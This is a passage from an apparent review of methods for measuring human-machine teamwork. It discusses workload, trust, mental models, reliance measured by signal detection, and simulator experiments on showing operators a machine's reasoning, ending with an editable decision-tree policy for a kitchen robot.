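| Performance (higher means worse) | 40 | 2 |
| Effort | 60 | 3 |
| Frustration | 30 | 1 |

The weighted score is 970 ÷ 15, or about 65, while the plain average of the same ratings is 50. Researchers use both versions, so readers need to check which one a paper reports before comparing scores. The questionnaire takes too long to fill in during a task, so Vogl and colleagues added a single rating every 30 seconds, which can catch a brief peak that people forget afterwards. Neither instrument separates the effort of reading the machine's display from the effort of the rescue.

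In trust questionnaires, people report whether they understand a system and expect it to perform well. Vogl and colleagues had pilots rate nine statements on a seven-point scale. Before the experiment, they also measured each pilot's general tendency to trust automation so they could control for it. Such questionnaires measure attitudes reasonably well, but a person can report high trust in an untrustworthy machine.

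Behaviour is not always a clearer measure of trust. The same researchers treated the share of time that pilots left tasks to the automation as a sign of trust. But in half the sessions, the system switched the automation on and off by itself, so the share in those sessions reflects the system's rule more than the pilot's choice.

Fluency questionnaires ask whether the team worked together smoothly. Researchers can check the answers against a recording by measuring how long each member waits for the other, how much of the time both are working, and how long a partner takes to respond after a handoff. Fluency scores need to be paired with a measure of the result, because a person and a robot can work together smoothly and still do the task badly.

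### Finding out what a person expects the machine to do

Researchers can study a person's mental model by interviewing them, asking them to think aloud, having them teach the system's workings back to the experimenter, or giving them cards to sort. In the workshop proposal *[MM/AI] Mental Models in Human-AI Interaction*, Sanchez, Yun and colleagues (2027) point out that these methods rest on different assumptions about what a mental model is, so their results are hard to compare. Interviews favour people who explain themselves well. Card sorting shows which things a person groups together but may not show what they expect to happen next.

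A drawing task is closer to how a teammate uses a mental model. The experimenter shows a map of the village, names a destination and asks the person to draw the route they expect the robot to take. The robot then makes the trip. If the real route covers 20 tiles and the drawing includes 14 of them, the person has predicted 70% of it. A fair score also subtracts points for extra tiles, because otherwise someone who coloured in the whole map would score 100%.

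The choice of test cases matters more than the scoring. For example, when a robot is delayed by mud, one person may blame a weak motor while another knows that the robot does not account for mud. Both expect delays on muddy trips, so testing them on those trips cannot distinguish their understanding. A dry uphill street can, because only the first person expects a delay there. Asking what the robot will do after it is told about the mud also distinguishes them.

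Machine-learning researchers use the term *simulatability* for how well a person can predict a model's output. To test whether explanations improve it, they show one group explanations of the model's earlier decisions and give another group no explanations. Both groups then predict the model's output for new cases. If the first group predicts better, it learned something about the model from the explanations.

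If a model answers 90% of questions correctly, a person who knows the subject can predict about 90% of its outputs by working out the right answers, without understanding the model. A test that asks people to predict a model's outputs therefore needs enough cases in which the model is wrong. The explanation for a case also must not reveal the output that people are supposed to predict.

Researchers often compare two team members' mental models by asking each member which concepts are related. Suppose one rescuer links six pairs of concepts, such as "mud" and "delay", and another links five, with four pairs in common. Together they name seven different pairs, so their similarity is 4 ÷ 7, or 0.57. In other versions, researchers ask people to rate how closely each pair is related and then correlate the ratings.

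Two people who share the same mistake score high on agreement, so researchers also need to compare each person's understanding with the facts. It isn't obvious what to compare when one teammate is a machine. In *Shared Understanding in Human–AI Teams*, Lindley, Burlin and colleagues (2026) use an agent's "understanding" to mean only the representations it keeps and the actions it produces. So if a robot has to avoid mud, a tester can check whether the mud is on its stored map and watch whether the robot goes round it. Asking the robot whether it understands would add little.

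### Analysing communication

Messages and their timing show how members use what they know. Researchers usually label each message by type, such as request, offer of information, confirmation or correction, and have a second person label a sample to check consistency. They can then count how often members offer information before being asked, or measure how long a warning about mud takes to reach a robot's planner.

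Kotalwar, Das and Rosé (2026), in *Searching for Synergy in Shared Workspace Human-AI Collaboration*, use a formula for how evenly members take the initiative. If *p* is one member's share of the team's initiatives and *n* is the number of members, then

initiative entropy = −(sum of *p* × log *p* over all members) ÷ log *n*

The result is 1 when everybody takes the initiative equally often and 0 when one member always does. In a team of two with a 90–10 split, it is about 0.47. A higher value is not necessarily better, since a rescuer who knows the village should probably make most of the suggestions.

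Communication analysis can follow a real team without interrupting it, but it misses coordination that needs no words. Two experienced stretcher-bearers may lift together after a glance. In a message log, their silence would look the same as that of two people who have stopped paying attention to each other.

### Reliance as signal detection

Appropriate reliance needs two numbers, the share of right advice that a person accepts and the share of wrong advice that they accept. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how well people tell a signal from noise, combines them in a measure of sensitivity called d′ ("d prime"):

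d′ = z(share of right advice accepted) − z(share of wrong advice accepted)

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve. It gives 0 for 50%, about 0.84 for 80% and about −0.25 for 40%. A person who accepts right and wrong advice equally often has a d′ of 0, however much advice they accept.

Suppose a robot gives 100 recommendations, of which 80 are right and 20 wrong. The table shows a person's decisions without explanations and two ways explanations might change them.

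| | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice accepted | d′ | Errors caught, of 20 | Correct decisions, of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without explanations | 80% | 40% | about 1.1 | 12 | 76 |
| Person rejects less right advice | 90% | 40% | about 1.5 | 12 | 84 |
| Person accepts more of everything | 90% | 57% | about 1.1 | about 9 | about 81 |

In the second row, d′ rises and the person makes eight more correct decisions but catches no more errors. The explanations only made the person less likely to reject good advice. This saves time if a needless rejection means a detour, but it doesn't make the team safer if a single wrong recommendation could cause a wall to collapse on someone.

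The last row shows why d′ is still useful. The person accepts more right advice and more wrong advice, and makes more correct decisions because most of the advice is right. A researcher who looked only at the number of correct decisions would report an improvement, even though the person is no better at telling right advice from wrong. Papers should report both acceptance rates alongside d′.

When a machine is reliable, it is hard to estimate how often people accept its wrong recommendations, because it makes few of them. With only 20 wrong recommendations, an observed acceptance rate of 40% is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 20% to 60%. Experimenters therefore often add errors, but this may make people more suspicious than they would be at work.

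A person can also agree with advice without relying on it, as when a robot recommends the dry street they would have chosen anyway. Researchers can separate agreement from reliance by asking for a decision before the advice appears and again afterwards, though committing to a decision first may change how people use the advice. Under d′, every rejection of bad advice counts as a success, even when the person's own choice is no better.

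### Following a team as it learns

A learning curve plots a team's results over repeated missions. If a team saves two victims on its first mission and five on its sixth, the team has probably learned something, but the curve doesn't show who learned or what they learned. The person may have got used to the controls, the robot may have learned about mud, or the sixth mission may have been easier.

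An experimenter can vary the order of the missions and give a comparison group a robot that cannot learn. Exchanging partners afterwards shows whether the learning depends on the particular partner. If the experienced person still saves five victims with a new robot, the person has learned something that does not depend on the old robot. If the person and the old robot each drop back to two victims with a new partner, what they learned works mainly for that pair. Testing them in a new village would show whether they learned about mud in general or only about one street.

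Some measures designed for operators of several robots are also useful here. Damacharla and colleagues describe *robot attention demand*, the fraction of task time that a person spends interacting with a robot. Its inverse, *fan-out*, estimates how many similar robots one person can handle. If a robot needs 15 seconds of a person's attention every minute, its attention demand is 0.25 and its fan-out is 4. A fall in attention demand over several missions may mean that the robot needs less help or that the person has given up on helping it, so the trend has to be interpreted together with the team's results.

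Machine-learning researchers often train a policy by having it play with copies of itself, and the copies can settle on private conventions. For example, two rescue robots might score perfectly by always handing over a victim at the north door, but a human partner who doesn't know this convention might wait at the south door. To detect this problem, researchers test the policy with partners it did not train with. A much higher score with copies of itself than with unfamiliar partners suggests that the policy depends on private conventions.

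The unfamiliar partners are usually programs too. If they were all trained similarly, they may share habits that people don't have. A policy can also pass the test by ignoring its partners and doing everything alone, so the task should include something no single member can do, such as carrying the heavy stretcher.

### Simulated human partners

Experiments with people are slow and expensive, and a person's first attempt at a mission affects their second. Some researchers therefore use a language model to simulate the human. Kotalwar, Das and Rosé ran 1,482 such sessions on archaeological data-analysis tasks. An AI agent worked alone or with one or two simulated colleagues, one briefed as a data analyst and the other as a researcher. The agent scored 0.71 out of 1 alone and 0.63 with both colleagues. The score with both colleagues rose by 0.13 when the team first recorded who knew what and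 chose who had to approve which actions.

Kotalwar and colleagues held the task and the model constant, so they could attribute the difference to how the team was organised. They also had a language model compare each session's record with a map of acceptable ways to reach the answer, which can show where useful work was lost. They cite earlier evidence that simulated teammates like theirs reproduce key patterns in the behaviour of real participants.

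All members of these teams ran on the same model, DeepSeek V3.2, so they had different instructions but the same underlying knowledge. Real colleagues are useful largely because they know different things. A simulated villager would have information about the mud only if the designers had thought to include it in the instructions or it was in the model's training data.

Simulated partners are good for finding coordination problems and choosing which designs to test, but testing how people respond still requires human participants. A simulated partner can't reproduce a person's fatigue, fear or sense of responsibility for a victim. It can fill in a NASA-TLX form, but its scores don't measure human effort. It also can't show how a real person's habits will change after months with the same robot.

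### Inferring misunderstandings from actions

Questionnaires usually reveal a misunderstanding after the work is over. In *Towards an AI Coach to Infer Team Mental Model Alignment in Healthcare*, Seo, Shah and colleagues (2021) tried to detect one early enough to prevent an error. In their main example, a trainee anaesthetist gives protamine, a drug that restores normal blood clotting, near the end of heart surgery. The trainee should give it gradually over five to ten minutes but may believe that the whole dose should be given at once. A sterile drape keeps the surgeon from seeing the mistake.

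The method starts with the possible beliefs and a policy for each one, meaning the probability of every action given the state of the operation and what the person believes. It then applies Bayes' rule to each member:

P(belief | actions) ∝ P(belief) × P(first action | state, belief) × P(second action | state, belief) × …

Seo and colleagues assume that a trainee with the right understanding talks to the surgeon more often than a mistaken one. In a made-up example, a trainee with the right understanding is silent at half of the steps, a mistaken one is silent at 80% of them, and the trainee is equally likely to be either at first. After three silent steps, the probability that the trainee is mistaken rises from 50% to about 80%. The program picks the most probable belief for each team member and reports a mismatch if the beliefs differ.

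In 300 simulated operations, 155 teams had a mismatch, and the program detected 119 of them (76.8%) before the trainee gave the drug. Its overall accuracy was 66.3%, which implies about 65 false alarms among the other 145 teams. Seo and colleagues consider false alarms less serious when a patient's life is at risk. In an operating theatre, though, staff might ignore a program that interrupted almost half of the teams that had no mismatch.

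The researchers generated the operations from the same policies the program used to interpret them. Real trainees don't follow a written policy, and some are quiet because they are concentrating. The program also considered only two beliefs and assumed nobody changed their mind during an operation. *Probabilistic Modeling of Human Teams to Infer False Beliefs* (2023) adds a separate variable for the team's shared mental model. It updates this variable and the estimates for individual members in real time, so that an AI agent can step in when they diverge.

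Better data on what people are thinking would help with such models. *Humans' ALMANAC* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) presents 2,987 actions collected from 25 pairs of people. One member of each pair could see a route on a map and had to help the other draw it, mostly by exchanging text messages. The participants briefly reported their thinking at three points during the task. Afterwards they labelled each of their actions with their own reasoning, what they thought their partner intended, and how clear the team's goal was.

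The researchers asked six language models to predict people's next moves and the labels. The labels helped the models predict behaviour, but the models had limited success in inferring people's reasoning. Raw accuracy can mislead because in the average test session people labelled their partner as "understood and aligned" for about 65% of actions. A program that always gave that answer would be right about 65% of the time in such a session but would miss every misunderstanding. The labels are also self-reported, mostly after the event, and both partners were human.

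Other researchers assess common ground by counting the clarifying questions and acknowledgements that partners use to check they understand each other. Lindley and colleagues cite a comparison on dialogue datasets in which language models produced fewer of these than people did. The count is easy to automate, but a model could raise it by asking questions and ignoring the answers.

### The same mission on a screen and on foot

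Most of these instruments work best in a simulator, so it matters whether simulated and physical teams behave alike. In *Examining the Difference in Human Behavior Between Virtual and Real-World Human-Robot Teaming*, Dallas, Getachew and colleagues (2026) had 28 people guard computer servers in two campus buildings with the help of patrolling robots. Half walked between the real rooms, and the other half moved through an on-screen copy of the buildings. Participants had to stop intruders and keep the servers from overheating in three 15-minute missions. The researchers paused each mission four times to ask SAGAT questions.

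Average awareness, trust and performance did not differ significantly between the virtual and physical settings. In the virtual setting, people with higher awareness scores did better at stopping intruders (β = 0.715, *p* = .016) and preventing overheating (β = 0.683, *p* = .029). In the physical setting, awareness was not significantly associated with either result (β = −1.849, *p* = .098 for intruders and β = 0.197, *p* = .569 for overheating).

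Dallas and colleagues suggest that strategy may explain this. The virtual group, working at a screen, tended to patrol and had to predict where trouble would start. The physical group, working in real buildings, mostly stayed in the monitoring room, where they could see everything, so their results depended more on how fast they could reach the other rooms. The physical group also described the robots as tools such as cameras or pagers, while the virtual group more often called them assistants.

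With 14 people in each setting, the study is too small to rule out a link in the physical one. The researchers ran a separate regression for each setting, and finding a significant result in only one doesn't establish that the two differ. If the coefficient of −1.849 is standardised, its size also suggests an unstable estimate. The comparison is still a good reason for caution. Equal average scores did not mean that people were doing the task in the same way, and a display that helps virtual teams by raising awareness may do less for people whose main problem is crossing the campus in time.

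An overall workload score can hide differences in the type of demand. In the last mission, the physical group had a higher total NASA-TLX score and reported more physical demand, but the virtual group reported more mental demand. The total would therefore mislead a designer who wanted to reduce mental effort.

### Choosing a measure

The table matches common questions about a team to measures for answering them. Several questions require more than one measure, because a single score often has more than one explanation.

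| Question about the team | Measures that can answer it |
|---|---|
| Does the person know what is happening now? | SAGAT in a simulator; SPAM if the displays must stay on |
| How demanding does the work feel? | NASA-TLX, with the six scales reported separately |
| Can the person predict the machine? | Route drawing or a simulatability test that includes the machine's errors |
| Do members have compatible mental models? | Similarity scores, together with each member's accuracy |
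| Does information reach the right member in time? | Coded messages with their times |
| Does the person catch the machine's errors? | Acceptance rates for right and wrong advice, reported separately; d′ as a supplement |
| Who has learned, and does it carry over? | Learning curves with a comparison group, then new partners and new settings |
| Can the machine work with strangers? | Tests with unfamiliar programs, then with people |
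| Is a misunderstanding developing during the task? | Bayesian inference from actions, once tested on real teams |

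## Simulator experiments on showing operators a machine's reasoning

Experimenters test whether showing more of a machine's reasoning helps people use it well by keeping a simulated machine the same and varying how much of its reasoning appears on the screen. Participants have included army aviators, nuclear control-room crews, ships' navigators, and students choosing vehicles for military missions. Students usually made better use of a machine's advice when they saw more of the reasoning behind it. Results with professionals vary more, and seem to depend on what information the display added and where.

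### Choosing vehicles for missions

Many of these experiments put one person in charge of several uncrewed vehicles. In the founding studies, by Mercado, Rupp and colleagues (2016) and Stowers, Kasdaglis and colleagues (2020), participants defended a military base with vehicles on land, at sea and in the air. An AI agent proposed plans and the participants chose between them. The researchers used the three-level transparency model to decide how much of the agent's reasoning each display showed. A display might warn, for example, that fog could affect a vehicle's speed in ways the agent could not predict. According to the summary by Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft (2024) in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, people used the advice more accurately when displays showed more of the agent's reasoning, and did not take longer or report more workload.

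Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft then ran their own experiment with 131 undergraduates, who each completed 200 missions. On each mission they had up to 25 seconds to choose between two vehicles. They had to weigh travel time, fuel use and how easily others could detect the vehicle, and the screen showed the importance of each as a percentage. Symbols on a map marked conditions, such as rain, that changed a vehicle's figures. A decision aid called the Recommender proposed a vehicle and was right 75% of the time.

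For half the missions, the display showed only how the Recommender weighted the three criteria. For the other half, it also showed which vehicle the Recommender rated better on each criterion, with bar graphs of its calculations and a symbol for every condition it took into account.

Suppose the ground vehicle needs 40 units of fuel and the aircraft 50, but rain on the ground route adds 15. The aircraft then needs less fuel. If the Recommender's calculation omits the rain, the fuller display shows a bar of 40 with no rain symbol above it, so a person who compares the graph with the map can see the error. With the sparse display, the person has to calculate the fuel totals and then work out why the Recommender's recommendation differs.

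Participants accepted more of the right advice with the fuller display (ηp² = .34). Partial eta squared (ηp²) is the share of the variation in a measure that a factor accounts for, after excluding variation due to other factors. By convention, .01 is small, .06 medium and .14 large. The fuller display had no detectable effect on the share of wrong advice that participants rejected (F < 1), but it improved their overall ability to tell right advice from wrong, measured by d′ (ηp² = .16). They also decided faster, reported less workload, and rated the aid as more trustworthy and easier to use, though these effects were smaller (ηp² between .05 and .09).

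The bars in the fuller display showed each vehicle's figures already adjusted for rain and other conditions, so participants had less arithmetic to do. Some of the gain may therefore come from easier arithmetic rather than a better understanding of the Recommender. The difference hardly matters for an operator who only needs to choose a vehicle, but it matters a good deal for someone who must later predict how the Recommender will behave on a different kind of mission.

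### Accepting more advice without catching more errors

Participants in this experiment were more inclined to agree with the Recommender when they saw more of its reasoning (ηp² = .18). Tatasciore and colleagues measured this inclination with a statistic called *c*:

c = −½ × [z(share of right advice accepted) + z(share of wrong advice accepted)]

A lower *c* means a stronger tendency to agree with the advice. If a person goes from accepting 80% of correct advice to accepting 90%, while still accepting 40% of wrong advice, *c* falls from about −0.29 to about −0.51. The students showed the same pattern, accepting more correct advice without following noticeably more wrong advice or catching more errors.

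Tatasciore and colleagues cite more worrying work by Bhaskara, Duong and colleagues (2021), in which people with a fuller display rejected less of the wrong advice and became worse at telling right advice from wrong. In *The Impact of Transparency and Decision Risk on Human–Automation Teaming Outcomes*, Loft, Bhaskara and colleagues (2021) found no gain in accuracy from greater transparency, and participants checked the advice less often. A display of reasons can apparently replace checking, because an explanation that looks complete gives people less cause to go back to the map.

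People's use of a machine's reasons also depends on how often they expect it to be wrong. In *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, Gegoff and colleagues varied the reliability of the advice and told participants about it before each block of missions. The fuller display helped people reject more of the wrong recommendations when the advice was less reliable, but even with it they kept accepting wrong ones when the advice was more reliable. The researchers suggest that participants did not examine the reasoning closely once they believed the advice was good. Designers therefore cannot rely on the display alone to help people catch rare errors.

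### Confidence labels and advance briefings

About half of the students in the 2024 experiment also saw a label describing the Recommender as "highly" or "somewhat" confident, which the researchers explained meant 90% and 60%. The labels brought no overall improvement in accuracy, speed, workload or trust with either display.

Participants used the confidence labels. When the Recommender was labelled only somewhat confident, they rejected more wrong advice but also more right advice, took longer and reported more workload. The gains and losses roughly cancelled out. Accepting all the advice would have been right on 60% of the low-confidence missions, so a low-confidence label could help only if it led participants to check the advice successfully. Tatasciore and colleagues found no sign that the fuller display made such checks easier, although they had expected it to.

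In a 2006 experiment by McGuirl and Sarter, pilots used an aid to deal with ice on their aircraft. The aid was right 89% of the time when its confidence was high and only 25% of the time when it was low. Seeing the aid's confidence made pilots less likely to follow wrong advice. Some rejected all low-confidence advice, which worked well because most of it was wrong. Confidence labels are thus most useful when they separate good advice from bad so sharply that people don't have to examine the reasons behind it.

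Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2025), in *Transparent systems, opaque results*, also found no benefit from confidence ratings. They had 56 students steer a simulated ship to avoid collisions with the help of an imperfect aid, and half saw the aid's confidence as a percentage. Students who saw the ratings followed 75% of the recommended turns and the others followed 72%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The ratings may have been too similar to be useful, since they ranged only from 65% to 80% while the aid's accuracy ranged from 59% on the hardest problems to 100% on the easiest.

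In another experiment, Pharmer and colleagues told 72 students in advance that the aid took collision regulations into account. The regulations favour turning right, and students in an earlier study had often refused when the aid correctly recommended a left turn. Acceptance of these left turns rose from 48% in the earlier study to 61%, and acceptance of wrong advice fell from 85% to 68%. This is weak evidence that the briefing helped, because the researchers compared two separate studies and had also changed the aid's algorithm. Elsewhere in the paper, they give the earlier study's acceptance rate for left turns as 63%, which would mean that it did not improve.

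### Army aviators and a workload panel

The experiment by Vogl and colleagues seems to contradict the results with students. Twenty-four US Army aviators, who averaged about 2,590 flight hours, worked on four tasks at once in a simple cockpit simulation. They kept a moving circle on a target, watched warning lights, answered radio calls and balanced fuel between tanks. Automation could take over any of the tasks and performed them about as well as a novice or slightly better.

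A computer model estimated the pilot's workload from what was happening in the four tasks. When the estimate crossed an upper limit, the system chose a task to automate, and when it fell below a lower limit, the system chose one to give back to the pilot. With *voluntary* handoffs, a switch changed colour to suggest the handoff, and the pilot decided whether to make it. With *forced* handoffs, the system made the handoff and the pilot could not override it.

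In the transparent sessions, an extra panel showed the estimated workload and the limits, and let pilots adjust some of the system's settings. In the opaque sessions, they saw only the switches. Each pilot worked for ten minutes under each of the four combinations.

Vogl and colleagues conclude that transparent displays raised workload (η² = .35) and that opaque ones gave better comprehension and projection (η² = .29). These figures come from composites of many measures. The averages for individual measures tell a different story:

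| Measure (higher means more of what is named) | Opaque, forced | Opaque, voluntary | Transparent, forced | Transparent, voluntary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-rated workload, NASA-TLX (0–100) | 61.1 | 61.8 | 62.2 | 59.9 |
| Multitasking efficiency | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| Comprehension, SAGAT (0–1) | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.57 | 0.82 |
| Projection, SAGAT (0–1) | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.72 | 0.54 |
| Radio task score (0–100) | 47.7 | 61.7 | 40.8 | 76.7 |

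Pilots did not rate their workload differently with the two displays (p = .765). Multitasking efficiency differed most between displays (ηp² = .92) and was higher with the transparent display, as were scores on the warning-light task. Vogl and colleagues treat better performance on these measures as a sign of lower workload, so by their scoring the two clearest differences suggest that workload was lower with the transparent display.

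The analysis may explain the contradiction. The researchers first used principal components analysis, which condenses many related measures into a few composites. The sign of a composite is arbitrary because multiplying all its scores by −1 leaves the analysis equally valid. A significant difference between displays therefore shows that the pattern of measures changed, but readers need the original measures to tell whether workload rose or fell.

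Comprehension was better with the opaque display and projection was better with the transparent one, so the awareness scores do not show which display is better either. The experiment shows that the panel changed how pilots worked, but it does not support the general advice to hide the automation's reasoning during demanding flights.

The evidence for voluntary handoffs is stronger. They raised comprehension with both displays (ηp² = .63) and improved performance on the radio task (ηp² = .65). Part of the comprehension gain may come from memory, since one question asked which tasks had been automated in the previous round, and people remember handoffs they chose themselves. Perception scores were somewhat lower with voluntary handoffs, perhaps because deciding took attention away from the screen.

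Trust varied with the handoff method (η² = .34), but the display had no significant effect on it (p = .098). The evidence comes mostly from where pilots looked. They spent about 13% of their viewing time on the fuel task when they had handed it over themselves, compared with 18% to 33% when the system had taken it. Vogl and colleagues interpret the extra looking as distrust, but pilots who had just lost control of the task could also have been sensibly catching up on what was happening to it. The trust questionnaires showed no significant difference between voluntary and forced handoffs.

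Vogl and colleagues recommend that handoffs be voluntary by default and forced in emergencies, and that pilots be able to call up reasons when they want them. An experiment with the uncrewed-vehicle task tested that last idea. Participants who could choose their display selected the fuller one on 41% of missions, more often when a mission seemed difficult, but they used the advice no more accurately than with a fixed display. The fixed fuller display did not improve accuracy either, so the experiment was a poor test of whether choice helps.

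### Control rooms and ships

One research programme with nuclear operators found that automation transparency improved performance in some cases but not in others. *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* (Skraaning and Jamieson, 2019) reports three experiments with licensed crews in a full-scale power plant simulator.

The first two experiments concerned automation of individual components, such as controllers and the interlocks that prevent unsafe combinations of actions. These devices can change the state of a plant without the crew noticing. The transparent designs showed automatic activity next to the relevant component and, in some conditions, announced it aloud. *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, 2022) reports the results in detail. With these designs, operators responded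 faster to disturbances, noticed more deviations, completed more of their goals and found the work less complex. Their self-rated awareness improved only when spoken messages explained both what had failed and why.

In the third experiment, an automated agent carried out the procedures for starting up the whole plant from cold. The transparent design gave operators separate displays that listed the agent's past and current actions and any alerts. Without these displays, operators had to infer what the agent was doing from the plant's temperatures, pressures and other readings. The displays made no difference to awareness, workload or goal achievement, but operators detected fewer deviations and verified less information when they had them.

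Van de Merwe and colleagues suggest that operators could not watch the plant and the agent at the same time, and that the separate displays drew their attention away from the plant. Skraaning and Jamieson warn against assuming that the benefits found for components extend to agents. But the third experiment changed both the kind of automation and the location of the information. An agent whose actions appeared beside the affected pumps and valves might have given a different result.

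Ships' navigators benefited from seeing an agent's reasoning. In an experiment from van de Merwe's thesis, *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*, 34 navigators interpreted the output of an autonomous system for avoiding collisions and groundings. They worked through 16 simple and complex traffic situations with four displays that varied in how much they showed of the system's decisions, planned actions, reasoning and input data. Fuller displays improved awareness without adding workload, but the navigators took somewhat longer. Tatasciore and colleagues cite the experiment as a reason for care where decisions are urgent. Because the navigators interpreted output and did not steer, the result is stronger evidence about understanding than about avoiding collisions.

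### What the reviews conclude

Reviewers who pooled such experiments have reached different verdicts, partly because they combined different things.

| Review | Experiments covered | Main conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Van de Merwe and colleagues | 17 in safety-critical work, compared in words | Promising for awareness and performance, usually without extra workload |
| Sargent, Walters and Wickens (2023) | 81, combined statistically | A large gain in accuracy and a medium gain in speed |
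| Rajabiyazdi (2023), in *How Machine Learning Transparency Affects Decision Making* | 46 eligible, 10 in the main comparison shown | No dependable average gain in performance |
| Vaccaro and colleagues (2024) | 106 on people and AI working together | The combination on average does worse than the better of the two alone |

Van de Merwe and colleagues sorted the 17 experiments by what participants had to do. The evidence was most favourable where participants judged proposals, as in the vehicle tasks, or supervised a machine and stepped in when necessary, and unclear where they only watched. Only two experiments found that workload increased. But 12 used people who were not experts in the work, the smallest sample was ten people, and only five experiments measured awareness, workload and performance together. In one experiment, SAGAT showed a benefit but the self-rating questionnaire SART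 did not, so the result could depend on the measure used.

The meta-analysis by Sargent and colleagues reached the most favourable conclusion. Pharmer and colleagues, whose paper shares an author with it, report that it covered both normal operation and failures of the automation, and that transparency also made people depend on the machine more. The gain in accuracy may therefore come partly from people following good advice more often, rather than from catching more mistakes.

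Rajabiyazdi objected to analyzing dissimilar displays together. She grouped experiments by how many types of information the fuller display added. For the ten that added one type, she compared the fuller display with a control that lacked that information. She states in *Meta-analysis of Automation Transparency* that these ten experiments do not justify concluding that transparency improves performance on average. In her own experiment, 24 chemical engineering students judged the condition of hydraulic parts with the help of a machine-learning model. Showing them the model's decision rules, the weights it gave to its inputs, or both had no detectable benefit.

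Ten experiments give an imprecise estimate, so there may be an average gain that they did not detect. Adding one type of information is also a smaller change than adding reasons and predictions together, as the 2024 student experiment did. Rajabiyazdi had not yet assessed the quality of the studies or the risk that researchers leave disappointing results unpublished.

Her method also shows why even a reliable average might not help a designer. A random-effects meta-analysis assumes that the true effect differs from one setting to another. It estimates the mean effect and the spread of true effects around it, called τ (tau). The approximate range in which the effect for a new system should fall, 95% of the time, is

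mean ± 1.96 × √(τ² + standard error²)

Suppose the mean effect is 0.3 standard deviations in favour of transparency, with a standard error of 0.1 and a τ of 0.4. The mean is fairly certain, with a range of about 0.1 to 0.5, but the range for the next system is about −0.5 to 1.1. That system could easily do worse with the fuller display, so a designer still has to test it.

Transparency experiments compare teams that have a fuller display with teams that don't. Vaccaro and colleagues instead compared each team with whichever member, the person or the AI, did better alone. Teams tended to outperform the better member when it was the person and to do worse when it was the AI. A fuller display can therefore improve a team that still does worse than its AI would alone. In Pharmer and colleagues' experiment with the briefing, the aid recommended the better turn 87.5% of the time, but students accepted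 only 72% of its right recommendations and rejected only 32% of its wrong ones. These rates imply that they chose the better turn about 67% of the time. Even if the briefing helped, they would have done better by following the aid every time.

### Why the results differ

Time pressure might explain why displays help some people and distract others, because a busy operator may not have time to read them. The navigators' results fit this explanation. But Tatasciore and Loft (2024) also tested the vehicle task under time pressure, and people with the fuller display still told right advice from wrong more accurately. A display that does some of the calculation may save more time than it takes to read.

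The evidence on competing tasks is also mixed. Watching the plant as well as the agent may have overloaded the nuclear operators, but Tatasciore, Bowden and Loft (2023) gave students a second task alongside the vehicle missions and still found that they used advice more accurately. Information about confidence may even help busy people. Alarms that distinguish "potentially too high" from "too high" improved performance in studies where participants had another task, and Tatasciore and colleagues suggest that people rely more on such cues when they have little time to check.

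Expertise explains less of the difference in results than it first seems to. Skraaning and Jamieson used licensed operators in all three experiments, so a difference between experts and novices cannot explain the change in the third. Tatasciore and colleagues also cite studies with professionals in aviation, driving and other fields that generally favour transparency. The aviators were experienced at flying, but they too were beginners with the automation, which was built for the experiment.

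The content of the displays explains the results better. The students saw the calculation behind the choice in front of them. The component displays in the control room showed operators which device had acted, where they were already looking. The aviators' panel showed why the system might take over a task, but it could not help them answer a radio call or balance the tanks. The agent displays in the third nuclear experiment showed the agent's procedure while the crew also needed to watch the plant. Information seems to help people most when it bears on their next decision and appears where they make it. The experiments differ in many other ways, so this remains a hypothesis until someone varies content and location separately with the same crew and machine.

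People also need something to check the reasoning against. The map gave the students independent evidence, since it showed the rain whether or not the Recommender had counted it. In a real operation, the machine's sensors may be the only source of evidence, and a graph of its reasoning can then reveal a calculation error but not a faulty sensor reading. Even with the map, the students caught no more errors when they had the fuller display. They had a reason not to look too hard, because the researchers had included some missions in which the Recommender made a small mistake but still chose the right vehicle. Students who found a mistake therefore had to work out whether it changed the choice of vehicle.

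### What short sessions cannot show about learning

The students' session lasted two hours, the ship-steering experiments took about 45 minutes, and the aviators spent 40 minutes on the measured tasks. People certainly learn in that time, but it is harder to tell whether they learn how the machine works, because the experimenters measured performance while the display was still on the screen.

The 2024 experiment could provide some evidence, because half of the students used the fuller display for their first 100 missions and the other half used it for their last 100. If the fuller display taught students how the Recommender tends to fail, those who used it first should have done better with the sparse display than those who started with the sparse one. The published comparison averages over the two orders, which is the right way to isolate the effect of the display but hides any such carry-over.

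Students also found out after every mission whether they and the Recommender had been right. Operators outside a simulator seldom get such prompt feedback, and if they reject a plan they may never learn how it would have turned out. They could therefore hold a wrong idea of the machine's weaknesses for months.

The machines in these experiments did not learn. The Recommender was right 75% of the time from the first mission to the last and kept making the same kinds of mistake, so participants never had to notice that an update had fixed one weakness and introduced another. Vogl and colleagues point out that trust may develop over longer use, as people repeatedly see the automation succeed and fail, and call for studies that follow people over time.

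A two-hour session cannot show whether people have learned how the machine reasons or only where to look on the screen. With longer use, they might get better at spotting errors, or they might decide that the graph is usually right and not worth reading. A longer study could remove the display after several weeks and ask people to predict the machine's advice in new cases. It could also change one of the machine's rules without warning and count how many missions pass before anyone notices.

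## Experiments with machine teammates whose rules people can read and edit

In the simulator experiments, an operator who found a fault in the machine's reasoning could reject the recommendation, but the machine would make the same mistake on a later mission. Some researchers instead build a machine's policy from rules that people can read, so that a person can change the rule that caused the mistake. They mostly test these policies in games where a person and a machine act at the same time and often need what the other is carrying.

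### A kitchen robot with four rules

Suppose a robot and a person make onion soup together. The robot's policy might be this illustrative decision tree:

- Is the robot holding an onion?
  - Yes. Is the pot full?
    - Yes: put the onion on the counter.
    - No: put the onion in the pot.
  - No. Is a soup ready?
    - Yes: fetch a dish.
    - No: fetch an onion.

A person works out what the robot will do by answering two questions to reach a *leaf*, the action at the end of a branch. If the person is standing next to the pot, it may be quicker for the robot to pass its onions across the counter. The person changes only the leaf "put the onion in the pot" to "put the onion on the counter". The question about the pot now makes no difference, so the person can delete it.

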